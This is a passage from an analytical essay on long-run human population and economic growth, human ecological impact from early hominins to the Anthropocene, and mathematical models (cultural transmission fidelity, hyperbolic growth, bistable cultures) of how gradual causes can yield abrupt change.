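The totals in between are less reliable than they look in a table. Historians often fill gaps with their own assumptions about how populations grow, so a model that fits their numbers may only be recovering those assumptions. The estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is enough to affect whether growth seems to speed up over the next 1,500 years. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had modelled the long-run data said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than informal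 argument.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) is the best-known attempt to divide this history into periods. It describes three periods of steady exponential growth: foraging (which Hanson calls hunting), farming and industry. His blog post *The Growth Groove Game* gives the short version. Starting two million years ago, foragers doubled in number about every 250,000 years. Starting ten thousand years ago, farmers doubled about every thousand years. For the past two hundred years or so, world product, the value of everything people produce, has doubled about every 15 years.

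The first two doubling times are easy to check. Hanson starts with 10,000 people two million years ago. If there were four million people 10,000 years ago and one billion in 1800:

foraging: 1,990,000 × 0.693 ÷ ln(4,000,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 230,000 years

farming: 9,800 × 0.693 ÷ ln(1,000,000,000 ÷ 4,000,000) ≈ 1,230 years

The population's doubling time during the farming era would be 980 years if farming began with one million people and 1,470 years if it began with ten million. Hanson's "thousand years" is therefore at the fast end of a plausible range, and Zahid and colleagues' 1,700 years is slower than all of these estimates.

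Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, rather than calculating his figures from endpoints. He used two kinds of model. In the simpler one, each mode grows exponentially and world product is the sum of the modes. Farming can then grow quickly for thousands of years while it is too small to affect the total, until it overtakes foraging in about 4700 BC. The endpoint calculation includes this early period, when the total grew slowly, which is one reason it gives a longer doubling time. The second model adds a number for each transition that sets how sharp it is. The best fit has a sharp transition to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and a gradual one to industry.

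| Period | People, from endpoints | Sum of exponentials | Model with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 1,230 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 74 years | 58 years, then 15 (product) | 6.3 years (product) |

In the model, the economy's doubling time approaches 6.3 years. World product was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explains the difference by saying that the transition was still under way.

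The foraging mode rests on very little evidence. Only two of the 54 estimates are from before 10,000 BC: 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The first is an effective population size inferred from genetic evidence, so the head count could have been much higher. If it was 100,000, the doubling time becomes about 370,000 years. The second estimate falls about 60,000 years after the end of Hu and colleagues' proposed crash. Half a million people could hardly have descended from 1,280 breeders in that time at anything like the foraging growth rate, though many of them could have belonged to other populations. Hanson's source for the early figures says only that the evidence "cannot reject exponential growth", which does not show that growth was exponential.

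Hanson reports that his sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for a single hyperbolic curve. This comparison overstates his model's advantage, because his model has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola. Michael Kremer and David Roodman have instead modelled the same long history as continuous acceleration.

### From people to product

Hanson's first two doubling times in effect track population, but his third tracks world product, because product has grown much faster than population in the past century or two. For earlier periods, he measures product as the number of people living at subsistence level, assuming that income per person hardly changed. On that assumption, population and product grew together, because extra food let more people survive but left each about as poor as before.

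Switching from population to economic product is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do, but it makes the industrial transition look larger. Population growth became about 190 times as fast with farming and then about 17 times as fast with industry. Using the 15-year doubling time for product makes the second increase about 80-fold. Hanson's statement that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before is true of his preferred model, but not of population.

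Brains reached their modern size more than 60,000 years before farming began, and both measures accelerated long after that. If brains could already support farming by then, over 2,000 generations passed before anyone farmed. While brains were still growing, population also grew slowly, doubling every 230,000 years, though this was about eight times as fast as brain volume grew. Large brains may have been necessary for farming and industry, but further growth in brain size cannot explain why population growth accelerated when it did.

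### Whether farming was a discontinuity

AI Impacts' formula makes the change look enormous. The population took 230,000 years to double at the foraging rate and 1,230 years at the farming rate, so the first doubling under farming counts as a discontinuity of almost 229,000 years. Even one year of growth at the farming rate equals about 190 years at the foraging rate, which is above the threshold for a large discontinuity. In a world of four million people, that year would have added about 2,300 people.

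No one could detect such a change in a year, and ordinary fluctuations would hide it for much longer. In Wyoming and Colorado, the population was above or below its long-term trend by a factor of more than 1.25 about half the time. At the average foraging growth rate, a 25% rise would take 74,000 years. World population would have fluctuated less, since a boom in one region could offset a decline in another, but the trend was so slow that almost any century of strong growth would qualify as a discontinuity. The formula also requires an established trend, which two estimates spread over two million years do not provide.

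Farming is better described as a change in growth rate than as a jump in population. A farming population growing at the average rate would have increased by about 4% during a seventy-year life. Since 1800, the population has grown by about 90% over the same span, enough for people to notice. Growth still took generations to reach its full rate. In Hanson's sum of exponentials, the 58-year mode became the largest in 1730 and the 15-year mode only in 1903.

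Hanson calls the transitions quick because each took much less time than one doubling at the old rate. The standard is sensible, but it is generous for foragers, whose doubling time was 230,000 years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he says his model implies that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, a span of 95,000 years that still counts as quick by this standard.

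## Extinctions, land, biomass and energy: how human impact on the planet grew

Even a small population can wipe out a species or burn down a forest, so human impact may have started to grow long before the number of people did. Because ecological impact has no single unit, researchers count extinct species, map the land people use, estimate the weight of animals and buildings, and add up energy use. Proposed starting dates for the rise in impact range from four million years ago to the 1950s, although people commonly describe the rise as abrupt.

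### Early hominins and African wildlife

The earliest proposed impact is on the large carnivores of East Africa, which once included sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters. In *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) analysed 279 fossil occurrences of 88 carnivore species from the past four million years. They treated species above and below 21 kilograms separately, because larger carnivores depend on large prey and would have competed with hominins for meat. They tested whether extinction rates followed temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or hominin brain size.

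Small carnivores died out at a constant rate, while the rate for large ones rose sharply. Brain size and forest cover each explained this rise well. Forests shrank as brains grew, and the two trends match so closely (R² = 0.87) that which one mattered cannot be determined from the fossils alone.

To separate them, Faurby and colleagues studied present-day Africa, where large species make up a smaller share of carnivores in places with more human influence or more rain. They projected this pattern onto past climates and found that the share should have stayed nearly constant, but it fell steadily. In North America, where they expected forests to have shrunk too, the share of large carnivores rose slightly, from 34–37% to 42–43%. They concluded that hominins caused the decline, at first probably by scavenging and driving carnivores off their kills.

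The comparison with present-day Africa is weak evidence about early hominins, because human influence now includes farms, roads and guns. The timing is also a problem. A model in which brain size mattered for the whole four million years did better than models in which it began to matter later. Faurby and colleagues see this as a sign that hominins stole meat before they hunted. But hominins four million years ago had small brains and no known stone tools, so brain size may have risen alongside the real cause.

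In *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018) found no hominin role in the loss of the largest plant-eaters, those weighing about a tonne or more. They used more than 100 fossil collections from eastern Africa covering seven million years, during which 28 lineages disappeared (The Leakey Foundation, *What Drove Africa's Megaherbivores to Extinction?*). The decline began about 4.6 million years ago, over a million years before the first evidence of toolmaking or butchery, and did not speed up when *Homo erectus* appeared. The researchers attribute it to spreading grassland, which left less food for animals that ate trees and shrubs.

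In Arizona State University's *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018), John Rowan adds that if hominins had caused the decline, it should look "more step-like" and follow milestones in their evolution. This holds only if their abilities improved in steps. If they improved gradually, as brain size did over the long term, a gradual decline would not be evidence against hominins as the cause. The decline's early start is stronger evidence against them.

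A newer study casts doubt on whether large size made animals more likely to die out. Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026), in *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, modelled 396 species of hoofed mammals and elephant relatives over 23 million years. As Africa dried out, extinction rates tripled, but they were slightly lower for the largest species than for the smallest. The largest animals declined mainly because few new species replaced those that were lost. At peak dryness, species under 45 kilograms produced new species 2.2 times as fast as those over a tonne.

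Hominins could have harmed carnivores without affecting giant herbivores, so both teams could be right. Paul Koch, a co-author of the herbivore study, suggests that sabre-toothed cats died out with their prey. Faurby and colleagues reply that these cats mostly ate medium-sized animals. There is good evidence against an early hominin effect on giant herbivores, but an early effect on carnivores is plausible, though unproven. Both declines lasted millions of years, with no sudden drop when a new hominin appeared.

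### The extinctions of the past 50,000 years

The loss of large animals after modern humans spread around the world was much faster. According to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), only 11 of 57 megaherbivore species survived to the year 1000. The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized marsupials. Few species of small mammals, plants or sea creatures died out over the same period.

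The dates vary greatly from place to place.

| Place | Main losses of large animals, years ago |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | 60,000 to 40,000 |
| Eurasia | 60,000 to 5,000, depending on region |
| Japan | 25,000 to 16,000 |
| North and South America | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 |
| Antilles | About 4,000 |
| Madagascar | About 1,000 |
| New Zealand | About 600 |

Researchers have mainly blamed the extinctions of large animals on humans, climate change or both. Svenning and colleagues firmly blame humans. Large animals had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them harsher than the last. Relatives of elephants had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. Severe losses also occurred in places with fairly stable climates, such as California and southern Australia. Where no earlier hominins had lived, well-dated extinctions always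 occurred around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

Fungal spores give a finer record. Some fungi grow on the dung of large herbivores, so a fall in their spores in lake mud suggests the animals had become scarce. At one Australian site, spores declined 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much.

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared countries worldwide and found that the history of human settlement explained the severity of extinction better than climate did. Svenning co-wrote that study, so it is not independent support for the review. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon*, however, argues that each ecosystem probably faced its own combination of pressures. Archaeologists have also found no sites in Australia where people killed megafauna. In Africa, Cantalapiedra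 and colleagues found no extinction bias against large species in the past 130,000 years, although Svenning and colleagues, who counted lost species directly, did find one.

Humans are still the best explanation for the global pattern of extinctions. Climate may have determined when some populations disappeared, but it does not explain why island extinctions came thousands of years after those on the continents.

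Surviving species also became rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* inferred the past numbers of 139 large species from their genomes and found declines in 91% of them. As with humans, such methods can mistake changes in how a population was divided for changes in its size. The study estimates that the combined weight, or biomass, of large animals fell by 92 to 95% in 50,000 years, halving every 11,600 to 13,700 years on average.

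That average hides a series of regional collapses. These were not always quick, since people in South America killed now-extinct animals over about 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues reject the "blitzkrieg" theory, in which small groups of hunters swept through a continent and rapidly exterminated its large animals.

Population growth alone explains the timing poorly. At Hanson's average foraging rate, with a doubling every 230,000 years, the population would have grown by only 13% in 40,000 years. Expansion into new places could have had a far larger effect, since animals on a newly settled continent went from facing no human hunters to facing skilled ones. This change would barely show in the global population total.

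### How much land people use

Whether human land use looks ancient or recent depends on what counts as use. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (Lucas Stephens and colleagues, 2019) drew on more than 250 archaeologists' descriptions of how people used land in 146 regions between 10,000 years ago and 1850. It concluded that foragers, herders and farmers had transformed much of the planet by 3,000 years ago. The survey relied on experts' judgement, and archaeologists have studied some regions far more than others.

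In *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (2021), Erle Ellis and colleagues used maps of past population and land use to estimate that people already lived on nearly three-quarters of Earth's land 12,000 years ago. These maps come from models that fill large gaps in the evidence. People can live on land without changing it much, but foragers did burn vegetation, hunt and spread useful plants.

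By a narrower definition, the change came much later. *The Human Impact on All Soil-Forming Factors during the Anthropocene* reports that crops covered 12% of ice-free land in 2000 and pasture covered 22%. It also cites an estimate that people had altered more than 75% of ice-free land. *Holistic understanding of contemporary ecosystems requires integration of data* gives a conservative figure of 29% for the share of all land that people have significantly modified.

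Inhabited land therefore expanded mostly before farming began, as people reached new regions. Farmland spread later and at different times in different places, so its history is also a series of regional changes. Neither area can keep doubling. If farms and pasture cover 34% of ice-free land, their area can double only about one and a half times before they cover all of it. Farmland must eventually stop expanding, even if people continue to use the same fields more intensively.

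### The weight of mammals

Biomass lets us compare people with cattle and whales. To estimate it, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, multiplied animal numbers by average body weights. Our World in Data explains the method in *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). For people, the calculation was about 7.95 billion times 50 kilograms, or roughly 400 million tonnes. Wild animals were harder because global counts existed for only about 6% of land mammal species, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

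By weight, humans now make up 36% of all mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The original work estimated that all wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes, but critics proposed another method that gives 55 million tonnes for 158 wild species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that this method implies unrealistically large populations of a few species. Even with the critics' figure, wild mammals would make up only about 8% of the total.

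*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) extends the estimates back in time. It puts humans and domesticated mammals at about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s and 1,100 million now:

doubling time = 170 × 0.693 ÷ ln(1,100 ÷ 200) ≈ 69 years

Four million people at the start of farming would have weighed about 0.2 million tonnes, and they had almost no livestock. Growth from there to 200 million tonnes in 1850 gives a doubling time of about 1,200 years. This measure therefore grew about 17 times as fast after 1850 as before, although two averages cannot show whether the change was sudden.

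The total mass of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). This is equivalent to halving about every 98 years. Whales and other marine mammals account for most of the loss, which came largely from industrial hunting in the mid-20th century. The older figures are very uncertain.

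The rise in total mammal biomass since before the extinctions is much less certain than the wild share today. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans had increased the biomass of large land mammals, including themselves, about 4.5-fold. They took their starting figure from an earlier study. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues consider that figure far too low in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (2023). The table gives the competing estimates for herbivores.

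| Estimate of herbivore biomass before the extinctions | Million tonnes | Today's 740–950 million tonnes as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline behind the 4.5-fold figure | 200 | 3.7 to 4.8 |
| Calculation by Manzano and colleagues | 700 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Estimate from methane trapped in ancient ice | 800 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Manzano and colleagues assumed ten tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre across 62 million square kilometres of open country, and one tonne across most other land. Ten tonnes may be too high, because many of their examples are well-stocked African reserves. Seven tonnes is closer to the average for productive African reserves, and would give a total of about 500 million tonnes, still well above the lowest estimate. If the higher estimates are right, people mainly replaced wild animals with livestock, and total biomass hardly changed.

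### Human-made mass and energy

The mass of buildings, roads and machines has grown much faster. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020), Emily Elhacham and colleagues compared the weight of everything people had made and were still using with the dry weight of all living things. According to *The mother of all battles*, their results show that human-made mass was only 3% of biomass in the early 1900s and is now about equal to it. If biomass stayed roughly constant, human-made mass doubled about every 24 years over 120 years. *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes* puts the total above 1,000 billion tonnes and the doubling time at about 20 years, closely matching economic growth.

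Elhacham and colleagues dated the point when human-made mass overtook the dry mass of living things to 2020, give or take six years. Including the water in living things moves the crossover to the 2030s. Neither date marks a jump in human-made mass. With a 20-year doubling time, it is half of biomass two decades before the crossover and twice biomass two decades after.

Jaia Syvitski and colleagues cited energy use as evidence of a break around 1950. In *Extraordinary human energy consumption and resultant geological impacts beginning around 1950 CE* (2020), they estimated that people had used about 22 zettajoules (22 billion trillion joules) since 1950, compared with 14.6 zettajoules in the previous 11,700 years. Average yearly use was about 250 times as high after 1950. The figures for early periods depend on uncertain population estimates and assumptions about energy use per person.

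The comparison is striking, but steady exponential growth can produce it without any break. When a quantity grows exponentially, the amount used in one doubling time equals everything used before. Cumulative energy use rose from 14.6 to 36.6 zettajoules in 70 years:

doubling time = 70 × 0.693 ÷ ln(36.6 ÷ 14.6) ≈ 53 years

Energy use must have accelerated at some point, because a 53-year doubling time cannot extend back through the whole 11,700 years. But the two totals are not enough to tell whether that happened in 1950, in 1850 or gradually.

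### The vote on the Anthropocene

When geologists considered adding the Anthropocene, an epoch of human influence, to the official geological timescale, they had to decide whether that influence had a single starting date. A working group proposed 1952, using as its marker plutonium from nuclear tests that had settled in the mud of Crawford Lake in Canada. In March 2024, a subcommission of Quaternary specialists rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4. The International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result, although some supporters of the proposal challenged how the vote had been run.

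Supporters argued that a geological boundary needs a marker that appears worldwide at the same time, which fallout provides and farming does not. They could also point to the rapid growth in human activity since the 1950s, which *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* describes. Critics objected that a start in 1952 would leave out earlier effects of farming, colonization and industry. Some, including Ellis, preferred to treat the Anthropocene as a long event that began at different times in different places.

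The vote did not settle whether human impact accelerated after 1950, since both sides could accept that it did and still disagree about when an epoch should begin. Plutonium gives a sharp date because bomb tests spread it worldwide within a few years, while the extinctions and the spread of farming left no marker that sharp.

### Impact per person and impact through numbers

Total human impact is the number of people multiplied by the average impact per person. Either can grow without the other. For extinctions, the impact per person was probably highest when there were few people. Our World in Data notes that fewer than five million people were probably alive when many of the largest mammals went extinct.

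A rough calculation supports this. Svenning and colleagues count 134 extinct land mammals weighing at least 100 kilograms, or about one every 370 years if the losses took 50,000 years. With five million people alive, that is one species for every 1.9 billion years of human life. At the same rate per person, today's population would wipe out about four such species a year, far more than it does. This assumes humans caused every loss. Also, many of the most vulnerable species are already gone.

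Land use per person has also fallen. If four million people occupied three-quarters of the ice-free land 12,000 years ago, each person had about 24 square kilometres. In 2000, each person had about 0.007 square kilometres of crops and pasture, over 3,000 times less. Farming increased the total effect on land because it supported far more people on each square kilometre and changed that land more thoroughly.

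Human movement is a useful recent case because it depends on both population and technology. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025), Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues multiplied the combined weight of people by the distance they travel in a year. This quantity has grown 40-fold since 1850, when people mostly walked. Motor vehicles use about ten times as much energy as walking to move a kilogram of person one metre. Together, these figures suggest a roughly 400-fold rise in the energy people use to get around, ignoring the horses, ships and trains of 1850.

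The table splits each measure's growth into population growth and growth per person, using populations of about 1.25 billion in 1850 and 1.65 billion in 1900.

| Measure | Total growth | Population growth | Growth per person | Doubling time of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of humans and domesticated mammals since 1850 | 5.5-fold | 6.3-fold | 0.9-fold | 69 years |
| Human movement since 1850 | 40-fold | 6.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 32 years |
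| Energy for human movement since 1850 | 400-fold | 6.3-fold | 63-fold | 20 years |
| Human-made mass since 1900 | 33-fold | 4.7-fold | 7-fold | 24 years |

The total weight of people and their animals grew because the population grew, while the weight per person changed little. Population growth and changes in how people travel contributed equally to the growth in movement. Most of the growth in transport energy came from greater use per person. Movement is unevenly distributed across countries. High-income countries have 16% of the world's people but account for about 30% of human movement, while low-income countries have 9% of the people and about 4% of the movement.

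## Mathematical models: how gradual causes can produce abrupt effects

Population and energy use accelerated tens of thousands of years after brains reached their modern size. If brain growth helped cause the acceleration, something must have turned a slow change into a fast one after a long delay. Researchers have built several mathematical models of how that could happen. These models can show which assumptions are enough to produce an abrupt outcome, and whether rising individual intelligence has to be one of them, but they cannot prove that history happened that way.

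### Copying skills more accurately

Suppose a skill passes down a single line of learners, each of whom copies it correctly with probability p. The chance that the line survives k attempts is p multiplied by itself k times. Adding up these chances gives the average number of attempts, including the one that fails:

average length = 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

At 90% copying accuracy, a line of learners passing on a skill lasts 10 attempts on average. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. With 25 years per generation, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% extends the skill's average survival from 250 years to 500. This gives people more time to improve the skill before it is lost. If one learner in 15 makes an improvement, the line produces an average of 0.67 improvements before it ends at 90% accuracy, and 1.33 at 95%.

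The line lasts twice as long because going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the failure rate. The curve gets steeper as accuracy approaches 100%, but it has no threshold.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses this example to suggest that culture could have become much more useful quite abruptly, as other abilities made copying more reliable. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated the effect on a whole group. The group starts with two simple skills. At each step it invents a basic skill, combines two skills it has, modifies one or loses one. There are only ten basic skills to invent, and more useful skills are less likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland ran the simulation ten times for each combination of rates, with 5,000 steps in each run. They treated a lower rate of loss as the result of more accurate copying.

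The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in how rich and complex the culture became. The rate of combination explained 30% and the rate of modification about 10%, while invention from scratch had no significant effect. The figures overlap because the four rates had to add up to one. Culture accumulated only if losses made up at most half of all events, and it became far richer when the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

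The position of this threshold follows from the set-up, because skills disappear faster than they appear if more than half of all events are losses. The loss rate still mattered most when Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently. But a low loss rate did not guarantee rapid growth. In one set of runs with a loss rate of 0.4, half of the group's creative efforts went into inventing from scratch, and its repertoire levelled off at fewer than 80 skills. With the same loss rate but more combining and modifying, the repertoire grew into the hundreds.

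The threshold differs in other models. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, brain size and social learning evolve together. If most individuals already learn from others, large brains and social learning evolve under a wide range of conditions once copying is more than 85% accurate. If most start by learning alone, which is more plausible for early ancestors, the threshold rises to nearly 100%. The simulation was designed to make social learning hard to evolve, so both figures may be too high. They may still help explain why so few species have cumulative culture, since a species that barely copies may not benefit from copying slightly better.

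Accurate copying also takes time that learners could spend exploring. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, gave simulated learners a fixed amount of time to divide between lessons and their own exploration. More teaching helped when the task was too hard to master alone in the time available, but learners did better by exploring when the task was easier. The benefit of accurate copying may therefore have been small while tools were simple and grown as they became more complex.

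If copying accuracy caused the human takeoff, the abilities that mattered were those involved in imitation, language and teaching. Lewis and Laland's simulation shows little about the value of individual genius, because it did not allow anyone to invent a complex skill from scratch. The explanation can be tested, because it implies that traditions should start to last longer before toolkits become more complex. Measuring copying accuracy in people and apes would be a more direct test, but Lewis and Laland knew of no data on typical accuracy in any species.

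### Skills that spread or die out

Unless copying is perfect, a skill passed down a single line of learners is eventually lost. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, show that a whole population also loses the skill if each person learns from only one other. At 90% accuracy, the number of people with the skill falls by more than half in seven generations. The skill could stay in 90% of the population if it increased its owners' survival time by 111%, or if it were so easy that 47% of people would learn it without a teacher.

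The outcome changes if each learner can try several people. With n people to learn from, chosen at random:

share with the skill in the next generation = 1 − (1 − p × current share)ⁿ

While the skill is rare, this is approximately n × p × the current share, so each person who has the skill passes it on to about n × p others. The skill dies out if n × p is below one, and spreads until it reaches a stable share of the population if n × p is above one. Epidemics have the same threshold, at one new infection per infected person.

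The table applies the formula to learners who each have two people to copy. In the long run, the share of people with the skill settles at (2p − 1) ÷ p², or at zero if p is 50% or less.

| Copying accuracy | New copies per person while the skill is rare | Long-run share with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 55% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 56% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 82% |
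| 80% | 1.6 | 94% |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% takes the share of people with the skill from zero to more than half, whereas raising it from 40% to 50% makes no lasting difference. At 1.2 new copies per person, a rare skill needs about 38 generations, or 950 years, to become a thousand times as common, which would look instantaneous in most of the fossil record.

A population can cross this threshold without any change in individual ability, because only the product of n and p matters. With three people to learn from instead of two, the accuracy needed falls from 50% to 33%. An abrupt spread of skills could therefore mean that people had become better learners, or that they had begun living in larger or more sociable groups.

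One could tell these apart by looking at groups that became isolated. If social contact mattered, these groups should lose skills even though their members can learn as well as before. The repeated appearance and loss of behaviours in Africa fits this, but archaeologists dispute how closely toolkits follow population size. Chance also complicates the test. Enquist and colleagues note that most new inventions vanish almost immediately in any finite population, so a skill could appear and disappear several times before it took hold.

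### More people, more ideas

In Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), population and technology drive each other. Collins's *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (2013) explains that this requires assuming that more people produce more ideas and that better technology allows more people to survive. The first assumption works because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. The second is Malthusian, in that population grows until it has used up whatever extra income technology provides.

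In the simplest version, each person adds the same amount to the growth rate of technology. If P is population and g is a constant for how inventive people are:

growth rate of technology = g × P

If population is always proportional to technology, it must grow at the same percentage rate:

growth rate of population = g × P

Twice as many people therefore grow twice as fast in percentage terms. This is hyperbolic growth. Starting from a population P₀, the number of people after t years is:

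P = P₀ ÷ (1 − g × P₀ × t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The denominator eventually reaches zero, and the formula then gives an infinite population.

For example, suppose a population of four million in 10,000 BC grows at first by one part in 12,000 a year. The first doubling takes 6,000 years, the second 3,000 and the eighth only 47. The formula gives an infinite population around the year 2000.

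| Year | Model, millions of people | Annual growth in the model | Historical estimate, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.008% | 4 |
| 1000 BC | 16 | 0.03% | 50 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.05% | 170 |
| 1000 | 48 | 0.1% | 265 |
| 1500 | 96 | 0.2% | 425 |
| 1750 | 192 | 0.4% | 720 |
| 1900 | 480 | 1% | 1,800 |

In this example, the population grows slowly for thousands of years and then explosively, although the rule never changes and nobody gets any cleverer. The fit is poor, since the model's population is three to seven times too small from 1000 BC onwards. Actual growth seems to have been faster than in the model before the year 1 and to have accelerated less after that.

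Individual intelligence could affect the result through g. Suppose a second, isolated population starts at the same size but is 10% more inventive. It reaches infinity after about 10,900 years, when the first has only 44 million people. A small difference in ability, or a small head start, can produce an enormous gap in outcomes, so the size of the gap on a particular date would be almost useless for estimating how much cleverer one population was.

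Kremer tested the idea by comparing societies that could not exchange technology. Those that began with larger populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This is a suitable test because a model based on individual ability gives no reason to expect that pattern. But isolated societies also differed in their climates, crops and animals, any of which might have affected both their initial populations and their later growth.

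### Whether history fits the curve

David Roodman describes the best-known modern version in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He used gross world product rather than population, because he considers it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is simply four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion. The basic equation is:

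growth rate = s × (gross world product)ᴮ

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is one, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in the example above. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, so doubling output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5 instead of two. With any value above zero, output in the model still reaches infinity in a finite time.

Roodman also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later growth. When he ran the model from 10,000 BC, the date of takeoff depended heavily on luck. In one of 20 simulated histories the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not by AD 5000. The real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

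Infinite output is impossible, so the model has to fail at some point. A similar forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated population growth since the year 1 and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved as people in richer societies had fewer children, breaking the Malthusian link from technology to population. Ghirlanda, Enquist and Perc (2010), in *Sustainability of culture-driven population dynamics*, observe that most models of cause and effect in this field assume or derive positive feedback, so they may fail to predict such a reversal.

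Roodman then checked whether the industrial revolution was just part of the accelerating trend. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he had refitted the model to include the earlier growth. Growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. He concluded that 19th-century growth broke with the past, so hyperbolic growth makes the industrial transition less anomalous but doesn't fully explain it.

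Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the hyperbolic hypothesis in 2020, made the more basic objection that the early data are too poor to support the fit. Many of the ancient population figures are little more than guesses. The reliable evidence shows that growth is much faster now than it was before industrialization, but a few separate accelerations, as in Hanson's growth modes, would also produce that result. Garfinkel also cited radiocarbon research in which growth sped up at different times in different regions.

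Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He replies that Garfinkel mainly refutes exact proportionality between output and growth, and that weaker feedback would still make growth accelerate. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, but the data still provide only weak evidence for a smooth hyperbola over the whole 12,000 years, although they provide strong evidence for faster growth in recent centuries.

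### Cultures with two stable states

Feedback between people and technology can produce endless acceleration, but it can also hold a population at one level for a long time and then move it quickly to another. Ghirlanda and Enquist, who both worked on the 2010 study, had earlier built a model in which population and culture either settled at stable values or grew exponentially together. A change in how accurately people copied each other could switch the model from one outcome to the other.

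*Modeling abrupt cultural regime shifts during the Palaeolithic and Stone Age* (Aoki 2015) applies this idea to human evolution. In the model, people's innate innovativeness increases gradually, and at first their culture improves gradually too. When innovativeness crosses a threshold, culture shifts abruptly to a much higher level. The shift needs no major genetic change at that moment, because gradual change has already brought the population close to the threshold.

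*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano, 2026) models land that supports a population density of 20, in arbitrary units, if the culture is simple, and 50 if the density of skilled people exceeds 13. Half of the population is skilled. At a population density of 20, the density of skilled people is 10, which is too low to raise the limit. At 50, it is 25, which is enough to keep the limit at 50. Both states are stable, although the people in them have identical abilities.

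Now suppose the skilled share slowly rises while only one human species is present. At 60%, the low-density population has 12 skilled people and stays at the same density. At 65% it has 13, still not quite enough to raise the land's limit. At 66% it has 13.2, and the limit jumps from 20 to 50. If the population can grow by up to 1% a year, it reaches 45 in about 260 years. The change is also hard to reverse, because once density is 50, the skilled share would have to fall to 26% before the population dropped back.

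In this situation, a tiny increase in ability has an enormous effect only because the population was already close to the threshold. The increase from 50% to 65% had no effect on population size. An abrupt outcome would therefore not show that extra intelligence usually has high returns.

Kumata and colleagues used the model to study how modern humans replaced Neanderthals. They gave both species the same rates of reproduction, movement and learning, but started the modern humans at high density with advanced culture. Modern humans spread in two waves. The first brought a low-density population that coexisted with the Neanderthals. The second brought dense populations and advanced culture, and the Neanderthals disappeared. When a narrow corridor connected two regions, the first wave always got through, while the second could stall for a long time or stop completely. This shows that a head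 start can substitute for superior ability, but it doesn't show that the two species had equal abilities.

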